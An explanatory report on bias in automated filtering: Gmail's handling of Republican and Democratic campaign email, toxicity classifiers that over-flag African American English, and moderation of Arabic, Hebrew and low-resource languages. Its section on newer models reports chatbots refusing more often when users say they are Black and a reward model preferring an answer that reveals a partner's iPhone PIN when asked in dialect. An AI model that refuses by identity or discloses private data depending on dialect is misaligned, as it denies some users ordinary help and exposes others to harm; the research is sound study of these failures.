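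When the study came out, a Google spokesperson told Axios that Gmail adjusts automatically to how people sort their mail (*Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails*, 2022). The Republican committees replied that this couldn't explain the results for the untouched accounts, whose owners had expressed no preference. They were right about the owners' own preferences, but other users' preferences could still matter. CircleID's *Political Email Placement or You Are Not Special* (2020) explains that a filter has to judge a sender's first message to a new subscriber by how earlier recipients treated that sender, because spammers would exploit a filter that let all first messages through. If many Gmail users had reported Republican campaigns as spam, those reports would affect how Gmail filtered the campaigns' messages to each new account.

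Iqbal and colleagues raised this possibility themselves but had no complaint data to test it. They also noted that people rarely open their spam folders. An undecided voter is unlikely to move every campaign email out of spam every five days for weeks, so the results for the untouched accounts are probably closer to what most subscribers experience.

### How much of the gap was error

The accounts had signed up for all the lists. If spam means unsolicited email, none of these messages was spam, so 67.6% and 8.2% are false positive rates and Gmail treated the two parties' legitimate email very unequally. Google, however, defines spam as email that the user doesn't want, and no real person used these accounts. By that definition the study measured a disparity, but how much of it was error depends on whether the real people on each list wanted the email. Gmail made a mistake when it hid an email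 from a donor who had signed up and wanted to read it, but not when it hid the same email from someone whose address the campaign had bought.

In the published version of the study, the researchers say they couldn't observe how many emails each campaign sent, how long it had been active or how many users reported its messages. In its reply to the Republican complaint, Google (2022) also pointed to campaigns' domains, email authentication and whether they had built or bought their mailing lists. These objections are serious because a misconfigured domain can send nearly all of a campaign's email to spam, whatever its party.

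Google's objection that 34 accounts were too few for a service with 1.5 billion users is much weaker. The 22 untouched accounts gave such similar results that thousands more would probably have changed little. The number of campaigns is a more relevant limit, because the 67.6% is a share of emails, and a few Republican campaigns that sent a lot of badly managed email could have raised it substantially.

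Google could have tested its own explanation, because it knows how often users complained about each campaign and whether each campaign's email passed authentication, but its reply gave no such figures for either party. Outside researchers could check a small part of that explanation, since Iqbal and colleagues' public data include the SPF result for each message.

According to Google's reply, one of the study's lead authors told the *Washington Post* that people were misusing the study and that "Gmail isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed". The study found no reason to think that any of the services had set out to influence voters. This addresses only the charge of deliberate bias, because a filter can still do unintended harm.

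### Other counts

Email can also go unread without going to spam. In an earlier audit, The Markup (2020) found that Gmail put only 11% of political email in the primary inbox. It sent about 40% to spam and 50% to the "promotions" tab, which is on by default. More than 90% of the emails from Democratic presidential candidates Bernie Sanders and Amy Klobuchar went to promotions. Those emails would all count as delivered in an audit that measured only spam.

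The gap appears to have narrowed since 2020. In a 2024 test by the review site EmailToolTester, Gmail sent 4.7% of Democratic and 10.6% of Republican email to spam, a gap of about 6 points. The sample was much smaller, at 4,161 emails across all providers tested. It was also uneven, since the average Republican candidate sent 7.8 emails and the average Democrat sent 52.7. The test also found 40% of Trump's emails and 5.2% of Biden's in spam, but Biden sent about 47 times as many, so Trump's figure is based on few messages.

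A March 2026 report by Inbox.GOP, a Republican-aligned project, also concluded that Republican email fared worse. Townhall, a conservative website, publicised the report in *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* (2026). Both sources are on the same side of the dispute.

Inbox.GOP's accounts opened and clicked on both parties' emails equally. Townhall argued that the result seemed to refute Google's statement that its filters apply equally to all senders. But equal engagement controls only for the account holder's behaviour, and the senders may have had different complaint records and mailing lists. A filter that applies the same rule to all senders will produce unequal results if they differ in what the rule measures.

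### The complaint and the lawsuit

In April 2022 three Republican Party committees took the study to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law. Companies may not contribute to federal candidates, and the committees argued that Gmail's filtering amounted to an illegal gift to Biden and other Democrats.

The commissioners voted 6 to 0 against the complaint about Gmail's spam filter, according to the case summary in the FEC's *MUR #7991*. Their reasoning, given in the FEC's *MUR 7991* (2023), depended on Google's purpose. The law defines a contribution as something given to influence an election, and the commission doesn't count genuine commercial activity as a contribution even if a candidate benefits. The commissioners found it credible that Google ran its filter for commercial reasons and applied it neutrally, so they didn't have to decide whether it had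 made mistakes. The commission closed the case without investigating the filter, so Google's spokesman overstated the decision when he said it "reaffirms that Gmail does not filter emails for political purposes", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *FEC dismisses complaint of anti-Republican bias in Gmail spam filter*.

The Republican National Committee also sued Google in California in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent the committee's email to spam for a short period each month from February to September. A federal judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so the committee could appeal but not bring the claims again, as TechRadar's *Republican National Committee loses legal claim* explains. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026.

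The ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google* (2026), rests largely on the fact that the party wasn't a Gmail user:

- The discrimination claim failed because the party had neither used Gmail nor intended to.
- The claim that Google had the duties of a common carrier, like a railway, failed because filtering is a service to the people who receive email.
- The negligence claim failed partly because a duty of care towards senders could discourage useful spam filtering.
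- The request for an injunction failed because, by the party's own account, the problem had stopped in October 2022.

Google won on grounds other than legal immunity. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, notes that the lower court had rejected Google's defence under Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from many lawsuits. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the court was wrong to reject it.

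The appeals court's decision doesn't bind later courts, but its reasoning would make it harder for any small organisation to pursue a similar complaint. The choir in the last section has no account with most of the providers that filter its newsletter, so it would face many of the same obstacles in California.

### The WinRed warnings

On 30 June 2025, Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Republican campaigns, told Google it had received complaints that Gmail was flagging emails with links to WinRed, the party's main online donation platform. *Google Accused of Sending GOP Fundraisers Directly to Spam* (2025), an article in the conservative outlet PJ Media, reports that Google first blamed local settings. On 22 July, Google's support team confirmed that Gmail was labelling WinRed links as suspicious and showing users a red warning banner.

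Targeted Victory also ran a paired test, sending two fundraising emails that were identical except that one linked to WinRed and the other to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. Townhall reported that Gmail put a warning on the WinRed version and sent it to spam but delivered the ActBlue version to the inbox.

A paired test avoids the main weakness of the 2022 study. The two messages in each pair have the same sender, server and text, so a consistent difference in how the filter treats them must come from the link. An auditor can check for chance by counting the pairs in which one message goes to spam and the other to the inbox. If the link made no difference, either message would be equally likely to be the one in spam. The probability that it would be the WinRed message in all *k* of these pairs is then (1/2)ᵏ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten pairs. The auditor should send the pairs to different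 accounts and vary which message goes first, because filters learn from earlier email.

Two news organisations tried to reproduce the warnings and couldn't. In an article reposted by the blog mario-voux (2025), *Reason* magazine reported that it sent emails with real WinRed and ActBlue links, and Gmail flagged neither. *The Tennessean* saw no warnings either. But both ran their tests weeks after the first complaints, when the filters or blocklists may have changed. Google's support team had already confirmed the warnings, so the failed attempts are better evidence that the problem had stopped than that it never happened.

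Google told *The Tennessean* that an outside company had put WinRed on a blocklist, and that campaigns had sent emails with WinRed links to Gmail users who hadn't opted in. The blocklist was apparently SURBL, which lists domains and addresses that appear in unsolicited email. Its chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, told the security journalist Brian Krebs (2025) that WinRed had asked why SURBL had marked some of its assets as a risk. Dijkxhoorn said the cause was email reaching spamtraps and had nothing to do with politics.

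The paired test can show that Gmail reacted to the WinRed link, but not why the link had a bad reputation. An auditor could learn more by adding two versions of the email, one linking to a shop on the same blocklist and one linking to a Republican donation page on no blocklist. If Gmail flagged the first and let the second through, the blocklist would explain the filtering better than party would.

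### What the spamtraps recorded

Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that monitors spamtraps, published data supporting SURBL's account. In the last week of July 2025, its traps received nearly four times as many emails from WinRed as from ActBlue. Dijkxhoorn said SURBL's traps showed a similar pattern.

Spamtraps are better evidence than complaints in one respect, because recipients who dislike a party can't affect the results by reporting its messages as spam. But the published comparison counts total hits, and a platform that sends four times as much email will get four times as many hits even if its lists are equally clean. A fair comparison would divide the hits by the number of emails sent.

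The traps also can't show how their addresses got onto the lists. Dijkxhoorn thought campaigns had probably bought them. Many of Koli-Lõks's traps use domains that once belonged to somebody else, so some hits may come from old lists that nobody has cleaned.

Some conservatives blame their own side. In *GOP Consultants Stop Blaming Others*, Erickson posted pictures of a junk folder full of email from Republican campaigns whose lists he had never joined, and concluded that consultants were sharing his address. This is one person's inbox, but he had no partisan reason to defend Gmail. Krebs accepted the same explanation but went too far in dismissing the 2022 study as the "debunked" work of political consultants. Computer scientists wrote the study, and its counts remain valid.

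Even if SURBL was right about some campaigns, flagging WinRed would have caused false positives for others. WinRed processes donations for candidates across the party, including some who presumably email only people who signed up. When a filter treats a WinRed link as suspicious, it penalizes those candidates for other campaigns' mailing lists, just as blocking an IP address penalizes everyone who shares it. Because each party relies mainly on one donation platform, a single blocklist entry can affect most of a party's campaigns, even if nobody involved considered politics.

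On 28 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to Google's chief executive. He cited a *New York Post* story about the warnings and said that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice under the consumer protection law the commission enforces. Krebs quoted Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site *Techdirt*, who replied that the First Amendment prevents the government from policing political bias in a private company's editorial decisions.

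### Estimating the lost donations

The Washington Times (2022) reported Republican leaders' claim that Gmail's filtering had cost the party $2 billion in donations since 2019. They calculated the figure from the North Carolina State study, which covered five months of 2020 and didn't measure donations.

Buzzetti's opinion piece, *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, counted lost donations instead of dollars. Buzzetti heads the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group.

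Any such estimate depends on its counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the filtering. Analysts can't observe this, and there are several ways to overestimate the loss:

- The people whose email Gmail filtered may have been less interested than those who received it. Applying the inbox donation rate to the filtered email would then count gifts that nobody would have made.
- A supporter who misses one email may give after the next one, or after a text message. The filter would have delayed that donation without preventing it.
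- A forecast from WinRed's earlier results, or from ActBlue's results at the time, would blame the filter for anything else that affected one platform and not the other, such as a change in a party's popularity.

Google could estimate the loss more reliably by delivering a random sample of the flagged emails to the inbox and comparing donations from their recipients with donations from people whose copies went to spam. The result would still reflect the effect of all the filtering, including the filtering of emails that Gmail was right to stop.

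A lost donation doesn't always harm the donor. In *Hook and Squeeze*, data4democracy found that the people who give in response to Democratic fundraising spam were overwhelmingly elderly. An 85-year-old retiree in Ohio had made more than 7,800 donations totalling over $648,000, more than twice the estimated value of his home. Hiding some of those emails would have cost the campaigns money but might have protected him.

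Buzzetti's main argument, which doesn't depend on the estimate, is that Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL have great power over political communication while senders have little influence over them. He accepts that filters may be reacting to senders' behaviour. Targeted Victory, whose clients include senior members of Congress, waited about three weeks for Google to confirm a warning that Gmail was already showing to users. A small charity would probably find it harder to get an answer.

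### Gmail's exemption for political senders

In August 2026 Google announced the Gmail Verified Sender Program, which lets approved political senders bypass Gmail's usual spam filtering. The program started on 8 September, eight weeks before the midterm elections. Google had tested a similar exemption around 2022 and ended it in early 2023.

Candidates, parties, political action committees and other political committees can apply if they are registered with the FEC or with a state or local election authority. Campaign Verify, a nonprofit organisation, checks their identity and background, and each campaign domain may have only one verified address. Senders must also meet Google's authentication and security standards and keep their complaint rate below 0.3%, averaged over 14 days. *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google can suspend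 senders that break the rules, and their email then goes through the normal filter again. Users can still unsubscribe, block a sender or report a message as spam.

Mike Hahn of Frontline Strategies, a Republican fundraising firm, told Greenwood that the change was long overdue. But Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist quoted in The Daily Wire's *Election Spam Is About to Get Even Worse in Your Inbox* (2026), called it a "V.I.P. lane" that would flood users with unwanted email.

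The programme should at least make complaint rates more informative, because email from verified senders reaches the inbox, where users can report it. If Republican campaigns do use worse lists, more of them should exceed the limit and lose their exemption. If the filter was mainly at fault, the two parties' complaint rates should be similar. Google could publish those rates without revealing how its filter works.

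Small campaigns will find the limit harder to meet than large ones because, as with the choir, one or two complaints are enough to exceed it when the list is short.

Small campaigns can at least apply for the exemption, but a choir or a food bank can't because neither is a political committee, so their email still goes through the normal filter. Gmail already sets the same 0.3% limit for all senders, but only political senders can earn an exemption by meeting it.

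## Toxicity classifiers and African American English

A toxicity classifier looks for insults, threats and hate speech. It relies mostly on a message's wording, so it can make more mistakes with some dialects than with others. Researchers have studied this most closely for African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. It is common among African Americans, though many don't use it and some other people do.

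### How a classifier learns from labels

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments, ask people to label each one as toxic or not, and train a model to predict the labels. The model then scores new comments for toxicity.

Bias can come from the annotators, who may read an unfamiliar dialect as ruder than it is. It can come from the choice of comments, if a harmless word appears mostly in abusive ones. And it can come from the threshold, if a website uses the same cutoff for everybody but the model gives higher scores to one group's harmless comments.

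Misleading word counts were the subject of an early study at Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

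P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

The same calculation for "heterosexual" gives about 6%. With so few harmless examples to learn from, the model treated the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found the same fault by changing one word. Toxicity classifiers labeled "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight".

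Dixon and colleagues also used an invented example to show how a shared threshold can cause trouble. A model scores comments containing the words "tall", "average" or "short". Within each group its AUC is 0.93, meaning that a random toxic comment has a 93% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But the model scores all the "short" comments too high, so many harmless ones score higher than toxic comments from the other groups, and the AUC for all three groups together is only 0.79. An auditor who measured the AUC of each group separately would find nothing wrong, yet any single threshold would wrongly flag more of the "short" comments.

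The effect on users depends on what a website does with the scores. If it removes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss being gay. If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner than other harmless comments.

### Tweets in two dialects

Dixon and colleagues studied what people write about. In 2019 two research teams asked whether classifiers also penalize how people write.

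In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. In both, tweets that looked like African American English were more likely to have a toxic label. The researchers trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier labelled 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English, meaning English typical of white users. For the second classifier's "abusive" label, the corresponding false positive rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

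The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Most tweets in that collection were labeled offensive, especially those in African American English, so flagging nearly all of them would produce high accuracy. The classifier mislabeled only 1.1% of the toxic tweets in African American English as harmless, compared with 7.9% of those in white-aligned English.

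In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained simpler classifiers on five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used and one that Davidson had helped build. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The table gives one label from each collection.

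| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | African American English flagged | White-aligned English flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

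Activists' labels also produced a gap, so choosing sympathetic annotators wasn't enough to prevent one. One of the collections also labeled spam, and the classifier trained on it marked 2.8% of tweets in African American English as spam, compared with 1.5% of other tweets. An email filter trained on similar labels could have the same fault.

### What annotators bring to the labels

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would label tweets differently if they knew more about the writer. They showed 1,351 tweets to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" when asked whether a tweet in African American English was offensive.

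| What workers were told | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| To consider the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Since the tweets were the same in every condition, the difference must come from the instructions. The new labels may not have been better, though. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The survey article *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that this kind of prompting can reinforce annotators' biases instead of reducing them.

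Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared people's ratings with their answers to questions about race, free speech and politics. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. The study also found that Perspective, a popular toxicity-scoring tool from Jigsaw, gave scores for anti-Black language that were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on that scale. A classifier that learns from such annotators could therefore both silence Black users and fail to protect them.

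### Weak points in the 2019 studies

Neither team knew which dialect a tweet's author spoke, so both relied on a statistical model that had learned which words were typical of neighbourhoods with many Black or white residents. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that annotators might associate some of those words with abuse, which would inflate the gap.

Sap and colleagues partly checked this with tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their own race. Their classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive or abusive as tweets by white people. The ratio was higher, just over 2, when they used inferred dialect instead of self-reported race, perhaps because many African Americans tweet in standard English.

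A difference in flagging rates also does not by itself show that a classifier makes more errors on one dialect. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average. Davidson and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by comparing tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, one classifier still marked 7.4% of those in African American English as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the others. Among tweets with a reclaimed form of the n-word, most gaps shrank and a few reversed. Word choice therefore explains some of the difference, but probably not all.

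The 46.3% figure comes closer to measuring error, because it compares the classifier's decisions with human labels. But it probably doesn't describe ordinary tweets. The collection came from a search for terms in a dictionary of hate speech, so even the harmless tweets tended to contain words likely to trigger a classifier. Some of the tweets counted as "not offensive" had the collection's separate "hate speech" label, so classifying them as offensive isn't really an error.

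Biased labels would instead lower the measured false positive rate. Suppose annotators correctly labelled 100 harmless tweets in African American English but mislabelled another 50 harmless ones as offensive, and the classifier flagged 46 of the first group and all 50 of the second. The true false positive rate would be 96 out of 150, or 64%, but an auditor who trusted the labels would report 46%.

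Finally, researchers had built these classifiers for their experiments, and they were not the systems that Twitter or Facebook used. But Sap and colleagues found a similar pattern in Perspective, a tool that other websites could use. It gave a toxicity score of 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", a neutral sentence in African American English, and a score of 6% to "I saw him yesterday".

### Removals that users report

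There is less evidence about the systems that large platforms run, because the platforms hold the records. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco et al., 2021) cites press coverage of research inside Facebook in 2019, which found that under proposed automated rules for Instagram, Black users were 50% more likely than white users to have their accounts disabled. Managers stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The 50% figure shows a disparity, but it doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken Instagram's rules.

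Haimson and colleagues instead surveyed 909 American adults about whether a social media site had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Overall, 29% had lost content and 12% had lost an account.

| Groups compared | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender and cisgender users | 46% and 26% | 19% and 10% |
| Conservative and moderate users | 34% and 25% | 21% and 10% |
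| Black and white users | No significant difference | 16% and 10% |

The researchers then analysed 207 detailed responses from transgender, Black and conservative users and found that the groups tended to lose different kinds of content. Conservatives more often described misinformation, posts about Covid-19, hate speech and sexual content that broke the rules. Transgender users more often described posts that a site had removed as "adult" even though they seemed to follow its rules, including educational links about surgery. Black users more often described posts about racism and racial justice. One of them had written about historical atrocities against Black people and asked white people to confront racist relatives.

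The researchers concluded that platforms had usually been right to remove the conservatives' posts, and that most of the other removed posts either followed the rules or fell into a grey area. They considered some of the conservatives' posts grey-area cases too. Their judgement is open to challenge because they relied on users' own descriptions and never saw the posts. They also disclosed that they were all politically liberal and that none of them was Black.

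The researchers also didn't adjust for how often people post, and people who post more have more chances to have something removed. The survey question covers only removals that users disagreed with, so the results depend partly on how readily each group accepts a platform's decisions. The survey didn't establish whether a person or a program made each decision. It supports the claim that these groups had more grievances about moderation, but it can't show how much dialect or automation contributed.

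### Tests of newer models

Developers increasingly use large language models to moderate content. These models were trained on far more text than the classifiers of 2019, so one might expect them to distinguish a slur from a joke between friends.

They are better at this, but not reliably. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared five freely available systems on HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. Three of the systems were guard models, which are language models that screen what people ask a chatbot. HateCheck's harmless cases include mentions of identity groups, replies that quote hate speech to condemn it, and slurs that a group has reclaimed. The paper also measured how often each system missed hateful statements that contain no slurs or swearing. The table gives the results for English.

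| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Slur-free hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Conventional toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, large version | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The larger Qwen3Guard model made fewer errors of both kinds than the keyword list or the conventional classifier. PolyGuard caught almost all the hate but flagged more harmless sentences than the keyword list did. Error rates also depend heavily on settings. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", and if an operator blocked that as well, the small version would flag at least 78% of the harmless English sentences.

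HateCheck found in 2021 that four models wrongly flagged between 60% and 82% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The newer, small Qwen3Guard model flagged 52%. That suggests some progress, but the model still gets about half of these sentences wrong.

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would experience, because HateCheck consists of deliberately difficult cases. Guard models also apply a broad safety policy to chatbot requests, so the researchers were testing them outside their intended task. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. Their test had no separate set of sentences in African American English, so it says more about identity words and reclaimed slurs than about dialect. (The same systems did much worse in some other languages.)

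Studies have also found problems with dialect at other stages of building and using language models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 reward models, which score possible chatbot answers during training so that the chatbot learns to give the kind people prefer. The researchers used rules to translate a standard test into African American English and checked how often each model still chose the answer that the test marked as better. Accuracy fell for all 17, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model chose a refusal when asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but chose the answer that revealed the PIN when the request was in the dialect.

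Part of that drop may come from the machine translations, which can sound unnatural. When the researchers scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models gave significantly higher scores to the standard English versions, nine to the African American English versions, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly social media posts with no question attached, so they were unusual inputs for reward models. The evidence that reward models generally score the dialect lower is therefore mixed, and the evidence that they are less accurate on it comes only from machine translations.

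*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two chatbots from Google and Alibaba on 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. The chatbots refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. When the instructions were in African American English, the chatbots almost never refused, and their answers on sensitive topics were more negative in tone. The researchers suggest that safety training makes chatbots react to explicit identity words but miss other signals. However, the dialect prompt was an artificial sentence beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so real speakers' requests might produce different results.

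Emotion classifiers can also misread African American English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini missed joy about four times as often in text with many features of the dialect as in text with few. A moderator that mistook happiness for hostility would presumably flag more harmless posts, but the study didn't test moderation.

The identity-word problem has persisted, although the best model in Sabadin and colleagues' test handles it better than older systems. The newer studies also still find problems with dialect, which now include too few refusals as well as too many flags. They can't show whether the twofold gap reported in 2019 has narrowed, because they measured different things.

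Errors made by existing filters can also affect new models. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that the filters developers use to remove toxic or low-quality text from training data disproportionately remove African American English. The dialect made up as little as 0.007% of the documents in one major collection. The remaining training data contains few harmless examples of the dialect, much as the data used to train Dixon and colleagues' model contained few harmless uses of "gay".

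### Reducing the errors and what it costs

To supply the missing examples, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected identity words harmlessly. The average AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on artificial sentences about identity groups and barely changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The improvement was small, but people didn't need to label the added passages because the researchers could assume that nearly all encyclopedia text was harmless.

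Biased labels are harder to fix. Developers can tell annotators about dialect, as Sap and colleagues did, or recruit annotators who speak African American English. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes a cheaper method, using the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English as a step towards correcting the labels. This method depends on GPT-3 understanding the dialect, and it is doubtful that it does.

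Another approach is to stop the classifier from using dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) proposed adversarial training, in which one part of the system is trained to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation, while the classifier learns to prevent this and still detect abuse. This can work even if the labels are biased, but the classifier may also discard words it needs to recognise real abuse in the dialect.

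An operator could instead set a higher threshold for posts in African American English. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical set of 10,000 such posts, 300 of which are abusive.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Harmless posts flagged | Recall | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for everyone else | 20% | 1,940 | 90% | 30 |
| Higher | 5% | 485 | 70% | 90 |

The change keeps 1,455 harmless posts from being flagged but lets through another 60 abusive ones. Many of the targets of that abuse presumably speak the dialect themselves, so the same community gets both the benefit and the harm. The lower threshold may be worth keeping if a flag only hides a post until its author confirms it, but the case for the higher one is much stronger if a flag suspends the account.

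The operator would also have to guess each author's dialect and would sometimes get it wrong, and people could imitate the dialect to avoid moderation. Better training data could reduce both kinds of error at once, and the gap between the two versions of Qwen3Guard suggests that a more capable model can too.

A simple option with language models is to add a note about dialect to the prompt. Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that this could help, but they tested people rather than models. Haq and Saldías found that mentioning a user's race made two chatbots refuse more often, so a note that the author is Black might make a model stricter. They didn't test moderation prompts, and a note about grammar and vocabulary may work better than one about race.

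Operators need to measure false positives and missed abuse separately for each dialect, whichever remedy they choose. According to Sabadin and colleagues, if the usual error rate is 10%, an auditor needs about 200 test cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting a group whose rate is 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 for a gap of 5 points. Speakers of the dialect should write or check those cases, because machine-translated cases may measure the translator's mistakes.

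Some posts will remain impossible to judge from the text alone. Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a white user addresses a Black user with the reclaimed form of the n-word. The answer may depend on whether the two are friends, which a classifier could determine only with more information about both of them.

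## Arabic, Hebrew and less-resourced languages in social media moderation

The moderation systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested did much worse in some languages than in English. Most social media users live in countries where English isn't the main language, and the tools and staff that large platforms use to moderate their posts vary widely in quality. In poorly served languages, filters can remove harmless posts while leaving abuse online.

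### Why error rates differ by language

Classifiers learn from examples, which are scarce for most languages. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) report in *Content Moderation in the Global South* that about 64% of websites are in English, although only 16% of the world's people speak it. Researchers call a language low-resource if it lacks enough good, varied training text, so Tamil counts as low-resource despite having about 80 million speakers. Much of the Tamil text available to developers comes from government documents and classical literature, whereas people on social media often write Tamil in Latin letters or mix it with English.

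Language models also split words in rarer languages into less useful pieces. A program called a tokeniser first divides a sentence into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Developers usually derive the list of tokens from a large body of text, so common English words tend to get a token each, while words in rarer languages are broken up. The Quechua word *wasikunapi* ("in the houses") consists of *wasi* (house), *-kuna* (plural) and *-pi* (in). A tokeniser built from text with little Quechua might split it into "was", "iku" and "napi", so the model receives none of the three parts intact.

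Platforms that sort posts only by language have trouble with dialects. Elswah and colleagues found that models handle the Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia worse than more widely represented dialects. Human reviewers face the same difficulty, since a Tunisian moderator may have to judge posts from the Gulf.

Some platforms translate posts before reviewing them. Moderators in the Tamil study reviewed posts that software had translated into English, and nobody told them the original language. Translation can hide a slur that has no English equivalent, or make a harmless phrase look dangerous. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, a *Wall Street Journal* article (Schechner et al., 2023), described an Instagram fault that turned "Palestinian", an emoji and an innocuous Arabic phrase into "Palestinian terrorists".

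Human reviewers could correct many of these mistakes if they had the time and knew the dialect. But moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to handle 700 to 1,000 cases a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Their decisions also become training data, so a classifier can repeat their misreadings of a dialect.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. It also found systemic problems beyond a shortage of data. Interviews can identify causes but can't show how many errors each cause produces.

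### The BSR review of Arabic and Hebrew

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a war between Israel and Hamas, which governed Gaza. Many users complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing Palestinian posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy and business network, to carry it out, and BSR published its findings in September 2022.

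BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere. It also examined individual removals, account restrictions and Meta's internal data on decisions by reviewers and software. It published no error rates, because the data weren't good enough for formal disclosure. BSR states in its disclaimer that nobody should treat the review as an audit, although The Intercept (2023) called it one.

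BSR found both kinds of error in both languages, but in different proportions.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals per user | More | Fewer |
| Violations left online | Some | More |
| Classifier for hostile speech | Yes | No |
| Reviewers' knowledge of the language | May not have known the dialect | Fluent and familiar with the context |
| Number of reviewers | Too few for the surge | Too few for the surge, after recent departures |

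Meta's software searched for hostile speech in Arabic and flagged some harmless posts. Meta had no equivalent classifier for Hebrew, which helps to explain why it automatically flagged fewer harmless posts in Hebrew and missed more incitement. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because it was trained on decisions by reviewers who misread the dialect. At the peak of the crisis, staff had up to ten times as many cases as usual.

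The comparison of wrongful removals concerns error as well as disparity. But the number of wrongful removals per user isn't a false positive rate, because people who post more have more legitimate posts that could be wrongly removed. BSR adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers but reported no adjustment for how much they posted. It also had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules, so it couldn't say how much enforcement would have been appropriate.

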